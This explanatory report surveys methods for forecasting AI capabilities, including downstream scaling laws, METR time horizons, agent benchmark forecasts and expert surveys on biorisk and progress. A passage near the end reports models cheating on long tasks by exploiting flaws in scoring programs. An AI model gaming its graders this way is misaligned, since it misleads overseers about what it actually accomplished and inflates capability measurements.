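The researchers checked how much this matters by measuring how closely the results on each question followed training compute, using five families of models and twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the correct answer with the other options lowered that share to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

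Larger models often assign more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one. For any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these differences, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer.

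This complicates the advice from 2023. In the earlier paper, some of LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability the model assigns to each option. In 2024, the Brier score was hardly easier to predict than right-or-wrong marks, because it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so a smooth measure can still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they leave open whether these trends would hold for larger models.

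### Reliable on a minority of tests

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, July 2025) checked how often the second half of the two-step method works. It re-examined 46 tests that other researchers had used to argue that scores follow from loss. If the method works, the scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss.

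That happened on only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear line, or had no trend. These were ordinary, widely used tests. The study measured how well the formula fitted existing results and gave no average forecasting error, but a developer that cannot fit a trend to smaller runs cannot use this method to predict a larger model's score.

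The trend could also depend on the text that researchers used to measure loss. They compared models trained on two large collections of web text and other data, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on one collection seemed to do better than models trained on the other at the same loss on C4, but worse at the same loss on computer code. This makes it harder to predict capabilities from a single loss figure.

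Even the same test could give different results in two experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tests that two research groups had both used, and found clear differences on three. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The first group had offered fewer answer options, and the set-ups differed in other small ways. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

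### Accurate forecasts with a fixed recipe

Krajewski and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion five months later. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Their main data mix was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and they used the same architecture and training method throughout. To test the direct formula, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger.

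The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve tests. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On LBPP, a coding test, the error was 1.5 points, but this was 13% of the actual score because the models solved so few of the problems.

The direct method also predicted scores more accurately than the two-step method, with an average error of 1.5 points compared with 4.4 to 4.7. The paper describes these as averages over all its tests, but the figure for the direct method matches the average for just five multiple-choice tests, so the comparison provides little evidence about mathematics or code. On the same five tests, a formula with extra constants fitted the smaller runs better than the simple one but predicted the larger runs slightly worse. This is a common problem when a formula is flexible enough to fit random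 variation.

A second formula, which resembles the Chinchilla formula for loss, worked for models with different ratios of training data to size. Its average error on the runs the researchers held back was 1.8 points.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies asked different questions under different conditions, and both results can be right.

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
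|---|---|---|
| Models | Other researchers' models, trained on several datasets | The researchers' own models, with one recipe and one main data mix |
| What they predicted from | Loss | Compute |
| Tests | 46, including many with no clear trend | 12 popular tests |
| Results close to chance | Part of the evidence that scores are unpredictable | Left out of the fit if within five points of chance |
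| Measure of success | Whether the scores followed a simple formula | The error when predicting larger runs |

The fixed recipe is probably the most important difference. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models only on C4, scores on general tests still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics were close to chance. A forecaster using the formula fitted to the first set would have badly overestimated the second set's code and mathematics scores.

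A later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It relies on evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if their size, architecture or training settings differ. This does not hold when the training data differs. The paper concludes that small experiments are well suited to improving a model's design, but have limited power to predict large-scale results when the data changes.

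The same paper shows that the settings for small runs have to be tuned carefully. The researchers trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate. With four combinations of settings at each size, they could not see any scaling law for loss. With 256, they obtained an accurate one. Even then, when they repeated the fit with different samples of runs, the curves were similar near the data but diverged for much larger models, because each sample gave a different estimate of the loss floor.

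Frontier developers rarely keep a training recipe fixed for long, so they would have to refit these formulas often, as they would with formulas that predict loss. An outsider who does not know the recipe would have to use trends across models released by different developers.

### Written answers and repeated attempts

Most dangerous tasks require a model to produce something, such as a working program, rather than choose from a list. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied the written answers of the eight public Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, to 128 school and 128 competition mathematics problems.

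The models got up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. This matters for safety because an attacker can often keep trying. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

To backtest their formulas, the researchers predicted the largest Pythia model's results on the school problems from those of models trained with less compute. Predictions from compute became reliable only when the largest model in the fit had at least about one hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, that model needed about one thirtieth. For a planned run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer would therefore need a trial run of about 10^24 FLOP, itself a large and expensive experiment.

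The remaining error was about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate, whether the model had one attempt or 100. For a model that actually solves 5% of the problems, an error of that size means a forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the study covered only one family of rather weak models.

The researchers also tried predicting success from the probability a model gives to a correct worked solution. The constants in the formula relating the two hardly changed even when the researchers fitted it only to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the final forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a developer would still have to predict that probability for a model it had not trained.

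### Forecasts from the first part of a run

Two studies from 2026 achieve lower errors by waiting until training has begun. Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how other neural networks will improve (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, first published in January). It learned from 144 public training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 datasets. It uses a new model's scores from the first 20% of training, and the probabilities that model gives to individual tokens of ordinary text, to predict the scores for the rest of the run.

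The network's average error on 66 tests was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave that curve the model's true future loss. The network also worked on much larger models than those in its training data, a model with a different architecture, and tests left out of its training. Most of the advantage came from tracking each test's scores over time, and adding the average loss did not help.

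The method also predicts a range of scores, which a security team needs. The actual score fell inside the predicted 80% range 77.6% of the time, so the ranges were only slightly too narrow. All the tests were classification tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, and the researchers warn that results may differ for written answers.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues look for signs of progress that appear before a model can solve a task. They show the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each next token, giving more weight to informative parts such as rare words. A model that cannot solve a problem alone may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step. The researchers calculate 80 such measures, called proxy metrics, and pick the one that has been easiest to extrapolate so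 far.

They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They used results from the first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on. The typical error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 points with the proxy metrics, compared with 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. However, loss or compute gave a better forecast than the proxy metrics on five of the ten tests.

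One part of this work could help a developer choose its training data before a full run. Patel and colleagues compared 25 possible datasets using models with about one hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, and could usually tell which of any two would produce the better large model. But a developer cannot tell from this ranking how capable the final model will be.

The score forecasts come too late for the slowest safeguards. In a 60-day run, Hu and colleagues would have a forecast after about 12 days, and the proxy metrics could give one after three or four days. Either could still give outside testers several weeks' notice, or show the developer that it needs to improve its security before post-training.

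### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI made one of the few public forecasts of a frontier model's test score. It predicted both GPT-4's loss and how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished and used only information it had before training started.

The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. For each group, it fitted a formula to the average logarithm of the smaller models' success rates. The models used in the fit had taken at most about one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts were accurate for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

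This long extrapolation succeeded, and it was more accurate than the later Pythia results would suggest. OpenAI could control how its small models were trained, which probably helped. But a safety forecaster would most like to know about the hardest problems, and the formula can't be applied to problems that small models never solve, because a success rate of zero has no logarithm.

The same report includes a test on which the trend reversed. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of whether the person won. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, apparently because they gave too much weight to the outcome, but GPT-4 did much better. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline, and a decline in a dangerous ability could reverse in the same way.

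### Fine-tuning small models to see a jump early

If a small model still scores no better than chance on a task, a developer can train it further on examples of that task (fine-tuning) and see whether it starts to improve. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning makes the jump in scores appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. With more examples, the jump appears in even less capable models.

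A developer can use this to estimate when scores will jump in models that have not been fine-tuned. The developer fine-tunes several small models on different numbers of examples, records where the jump occurs each time, and extrapolates to almost no examples. This gives forecasters something to measure even when small models' scores are flat without fine-tuning, which the ordinary two-step and direct methods cannot do.

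To use this approach for dangerous abilities, the developer would have to collect good examples of the harmful task and train models to do it, so it would need to protect both the examples and the models. It would also have to know which task to test, because fine-tuning on hacking exercises would not reveal an ability that nobody had thought to look for.

### Dangerous abilities and long tasks

Snell and colleagues say policymakers need capability forecasts because of deception, biological risk and malicious software agents. But none of the five studies of score prediction since July 2025 tested a dangerous capability or a long agent task, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. The studies mostly tested reading, general knowledge, science, mathematics and short programming problems. Patel and colleagues state that they did not test agents.

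Krajewski and colleagues' experiments were also small by frontier standards. The largest run used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/250 of the European threshold. Their formulas apply to models straight after pretraining, and the researchers warn that later training can change the scores.

Long tasks could be harder to forecast than any of these tests, because small changes in the reliability of each step compound. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 8% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so this calculation may be badly wrong. To test long tasks directly, a developer would have to give every model on its ladder the same post-training, tools and number of attempts. The smallest models would probably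 fail every task, so the developer would also need a partial-credit score that predicts how often the larger models complete the tasks.

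## Extending trends across released models

Outsiders cannot run a developer's small trial models, but they can test released models, or collect other people's results, and extend the trend to the next model. A regulator can do this without any company's help, though with less evidence than the developer has. Most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use, so an outsider may know little about a model beyond its test scores and release date.

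### From many scores to a few factors

The scaling laws in the last two sections mostly came from series of models that one team trained at increasing scale with one recipe. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead builds a scaling law from about 100 public models, without training any new ones. This is difficult because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so two models with the same training compute can have very different scores.

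The forecaster first makes a table of each model's score on each test. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so principal component analysis, a standard technique, can reduce the table to a few numbers per model. The first of these numbers, a weighted combination of all the scores, accounts for around 80% of the differences between models, and many researchers treat it as a measure of general capability.

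Next, the forecaster relates this general factor to compute, separately for each model family (models of different sizes that one developer built in a similar way). Finally, they fit an S-shaped curve that converts the general factor into a score on the task of interest.

Here is an invented example. A family's general factor, G, is 2 at 10^23 FLOP and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. Success on a new task follows this curve:

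Success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (G − 4)))

The family would succeed 2% of the time at 10^23 FLOP, 12% at 10^24 and 50% at 10^25. A more efficient family that already has a G of 3 at 10^23 FLOP would follow the same curve but reach 50% with a tenth of the compute.

Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed smooth curves of this kind, and they could predict these abilities from weaker models. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler, non-agent tests. This is encouraging for safety because agent tests are expensive and scores on the simpler tests are often public.

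The method is weakest for a model family that does not exist yet, because the family's efficiency is unknown. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that a forecaster has to test members of a new family before using the method on it. A developer could do that with small trial models, but an outsider has to wait for a release. An outsider who uses an older family's efficiency instead ignores later improvements in algorithms and will usually forecast too low.

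### The best score at a given compute

A regulator cares less about the average model of a given size than about the best one somebody could make at that size. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how capable that best model would be in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They combined public results for about 5,000 models with their own tests of about 2,400 more. Many of these models share the same pretraining and differ only in what developers did afterwards.

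For each of six tests, the researchers looked for the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They avoided the single highest score because freak results are common. The boundary has this form:

Score = s + R / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log10 C)))

C is pretraining compute, s is the score at the bottom of the curve, R is the distance from there to the top, and a and b set the position and steepness. The researchers penalised models above the curve 49 times as heavily as models the same distance below it, which raises the fitted curve until about 98% of models lie below it.

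To check whether the boundary moves over time, they then sorted models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each period and compared it with the models of the next. On four of the tests, which cover general knowledge, science and mixed reasoning, the share of newer models under the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard competition mathematics, newer models repeatedly exceeded the old boundary. The boundary for instruction following also moved, but less.

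For models with 13 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the mathematics boundary rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, it rose from 15% to 52%. Freshly pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics, so the boundary rose more on the test where post-training improves scores more. Hacking and software engineering probably resemble mathematics in this respect, since developers can train models on both by checking answers automatically.

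The method suits an official whose only information about a model is the training compute reported in a European notification. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted boundaries are 83% for instruction following, 54% for hard mathematics and 42% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolating by comparing consecutive periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, and the largest new runs are usually outside that overlap. Knowing the compute also reduced the average error in the share of models under the boundary only from 3.6 points, for a flat line that ignored compute, to 2.2.

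Even so, the best scores among the additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, mostly stayed below the old boundary. Mathematics was again the main exception. The researchers warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary at any level of compute. Forecasters would discover this only after too many finished models had scored above it.

### Forecasts for agents at the start of 2026

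In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well the best agents would do. They started from release dates because they lacked compute figures for most frontier models.

The researchers used Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. The researchers fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, then an S-curve relating ratings to test scores.

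Before using this method, they backtested it against five others on 38 models and six question-answering tests. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated. For the best models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points when they predicted Elo rating from release date and then score from rating, compared with 12.5 when they predicted score directly from date and 11.9 directly from compute. Using a general factor like Ruan's instead of Elo reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but required test results that were not available for every frontier model.

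The backtest was easier than the real forecast. It contained no agent tests, and some of its test windows lasted only two months, while the researchers were predicting almost a year ahead.

Most of the tests have two forecasts, because elicitation affects scores so much. The low forecast is for models in a simple set-up with three tools and a limit of 50 messages. The high forecast is for the best public set-ups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, in the simple set-up and 62% in the best one.

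| Test | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Date of a strong score, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 90% around December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | None | 1 around December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

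The dates in the last column are for the best set-ups, except on RE-Bench.

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was roughly on track five months before its target date. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, put the best score at about 75%. The forecasting method assumes that the log-odds of a score rise linearly over time, so its predictions of 87% for January and 90% for about March imply 76% to 79% for August. The 75% is also far above the low forecast of 54%, but that forecast was for the simple set-up, so only a new model in the same set-up could test it.

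The other two forecasts look more likely to have been too low. On Cybench, the high forecast was only 11 points above the low one, because few people had yet tried hard to get good results from agents. The high forecast was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. The RE-Bench forecast came from METR's results, and METR had put little effort into elicitation. METR now includes RE-Bench tasks in a larger collection on which models improved faster in 2025 than before, though nobody can convert that result into a RE-Bench score.

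The researchers expected their forecasts to underestimate progress, because almost all their data came from models whose gains were mostly due to bigger pretraining runs, and OpenAI had just introduced o1, which spent more computation on reasoning before it answered. The wide ranges also make the forecasts less useful for planning. For example, a security team can do little with a prediction that expert-level research ability will arrive between August 2025 and May 2033.

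### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary tests have a maximum score, so a trend in scores eventually levels off. To avoid this, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then gets six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written like this:

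P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so k is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete 26% of tasks that take a person eight hours. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may therefore still complete some tasks that take a person a full working day.

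The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model works by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate is therefore little help in predicting whether it can carry out a particular attack.

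### How fast horizons grow

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most later estimates show faster doubling. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and about 135 days for 2025. METR (2026) published new estimates in January 2026 after expanding its task collection from 170 to 228. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit as of October, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a figure from METR's November update.

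| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time in days (confidence range) |
|---|---|---|
| METR, old tasks | Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) |
| METR, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) |
| METR, new tasks, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 (107 to 161) |
| METR, new tasks, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 |
| Metavert, October 2026 | Since 2023 | 129 (104 to 158) |
| Faisal, November 2026 | Recent models | About 110 |

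The differences greatly affect a forecast. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, 6.9 if it doubles every 131 days and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

Part of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the enlarged collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The line between them became steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A regulator who writes a time horizon into a rule would also have to specify the collection of tasks.

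The growth rate is otherwise fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the normal variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every task equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope, so a forecaster can be fairly confident about how fast horizons grow and still be wrong about when a model will reach, say, 40 hours.

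Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a flexible curve. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons came from this easy range, which makes the continued fast growth beyond it more impressive.

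### A ceiling for the next six months

METR has used the trend to judge near-term risk. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it also used the pace of the past few years to estimate an upper bound on how far performance was likely to rise over the following six months. It did so because a finding that today's model is too weak to cause a catastrophe goes out of date quickly. If a model at the upper bound would also be too weak, the finding should hold until the next evaluation.

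The size of such a bound depends on the past growth rate used and on whether the projection starts from the best estimate of the current horizon or the top of its confidence range. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2.9 hours, with a range of 1.4 to 6.9 hours. The table applies the growth rates from METR's old tasks, which were in use at the time.

| Doubling time | Horizon six months later, starting from 2.9 hours | Starting from 6.9 hours |
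|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 5.5 hours | 13 hours |
| 165 days (since 2023) | 6.2 hours | 15 hours |
| 109 days (since 2024) | 9.2 hours | 22 hours |

In December, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated its horizon on the enlarged collection at 5.3 hours, with a range of 2.8 to 12. It added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. After METR corrected a statistical mistake, its estimate for that model was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66.

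After only three months, the best estimate already exceeded every six-month figure in the middle column. Some of the excess may be due to the change of tasks, which had raised the estimates for recent models. No figure in the right-hand column had yet been clearly exceeded, although the 13-hour figure was very close. For setting a ceiling, allowing for error in the starting measurement mattered at least as much as choosing the right growth rate.

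By the end of the six months, nobody could properly check the higher figures. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The collection contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. With so few hard tasks, a model's estimated horizon depends heavily on one or two results.

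In January 2026, METR's Cotra also made a forecast that she soon considered too low. Her median for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent acceleration continued. By March, she had seen the result for Opus 4.6 and written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, according to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is close to the top of her range.

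That result came from a new set of much longer tasks. The title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), sums up the problem. A forecaster needs new tasks to keep extending the trend, but each change of tasks makes new models harder to compare with old ones.

Longer tasks also give models more opportunity to cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Metavert reports METR's finding that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the program had scored as successes. Such cheating inflates a trend unless somebody checks the runs by hand. Models may also have seen the test questions during training. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by checking whether models released after a 2025 mathematics exam did better on it than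 their scores on older problems would predict. They found no clear evidence of this, though a small effect remains possible.

### New training methods and different developers

A release date is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including compute, data and training methods. It works well while these improve at their usual pace. But a forecast based only on release date will be the same for two models due in the same month, even if one developer plans to use ten times as much compute as the other.

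The best example of a change in method that altered the trend is reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were the main cause. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the rate at which pretraining loss falls also changed, but at a different time.

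Progress sped up at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist split Epoch Capabilities Index scores by developer in November 2026. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it belatedly adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, whereas many people attribute the speedup to the help its researchers were getting from AI.

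The trend so far fits both explanations, but they imply different forecasts. If a company has made a one-time switch to a better method, its progress should continue at the new rate, whereas if AI is speeding up research, progress could keep accelerating. Separating the data by company also leaves very few models for each, so a regulator trying to predict one company's next model must choose between a little relevant data and more data that may not apply.

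Forecasters who know about a new method beforehand can still misjudge when capabilities will jump. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning would produce a jump in 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours that month. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, about half a year later than those arguments had suggested.

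Outsiders also see each model late. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, publishes time horizons only for public models, and skips some important releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By then, companies are often using better models internally, so a trend based on release dates lags behind the models that thieves could steal.

### From software tasks to hacking and biology

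METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The growth rate might carry over to a new field, but a forecaster would still need at least one measurement in that field to set the trend's starting point.

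Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the METR trend with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

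Automatic scoring explains some of the difference. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' SWE-bench Verified fixes that passed the automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The same article explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

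This is less reassuring about hacking than about research. An attacker needs code that works, whether or not a maintainer would accept it, and usually finds out at once whether a break-in has succeeded. Developers can train models on the same kind of signal. A regulator that applies a discount based on messy research tasks could therefore underestimate hacking ability. METR's collection includes cybersecurity tasks, but an improvement in the overall horizon could come mostly from the other tasks. The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking directly, so its results are a better basis for a forecast.

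The available data is less relevant to biology. Success in a laboratory can take weeks to confirm and depends partly on the skill of the person doing the work, so developers have fewer automatic signals to train on. But a model that cannot complete a long project could still become dangerous by giving good advice on one difficult step, which a time horizon would not capture.

The general factor cannot safely replace measurements in biology. Zhang and colleagues reduced their six tests to three factors that explained about 95% of the variation between models, but only the first rose clearly with compute. If a dangerous skill depends mainly on something else, such as whether the training data included specialised laboratory protocols, a model could gain it while its general scores stayed on trend, and an outsider looking only at those scores would miss it.

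## What experts and forecasters predicted

Extrapolating a trend requires past results, and some dangerous abilities, especially in biology, have hardly any. A regulator can still ask people for a probability or a date, usually specialists in the subject and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute has been asking both groups about AI since 2022, and the outcomes of some of its questions are now known.

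Surveys like these have well-known weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing (a question's wording changes the answer), selection (the people who take part may be unusual) and anchoring (people stay close to the first number they see).

### A virology test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI models would gain certain abilities, and how each ability would change the risk of an epidemic. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

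One ability that was easy to check was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The median respondent expected a model to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, only months after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Experts and superforecasters both predicted it at least five years too late. Models had probably also met a second threshold by then, for long written answers about biological threats.

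Part of the forecasters' mistake was to underestimate what models could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already did better on the test than the median expert virologist. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the same research, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. Matching the best team is harder than beating a typical expert, but a forecaster who knew that models could already beat a typical expert would probably not have predicted that matching the best team was five years away. Testing current models before the survey would have been an easy way to improve it.

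### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to predict risks to humanity and many nearer-term events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the same institute, scores their forecasts on the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them were about AI test results, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

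| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. When the Olympiad forecast is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

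Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected climate technology to progress faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Because the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, their better AI forecasts may reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI.

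The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it was no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend. Where a trend exists, a regulator should probably start from it and ask people what might break it.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The website AI Digest asked the public to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, about a year ahead, and 421 people answered. They were not typical of the public, since most had some professional or academic experience in AI and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

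| Test | Best score at the time, including o3 where available | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

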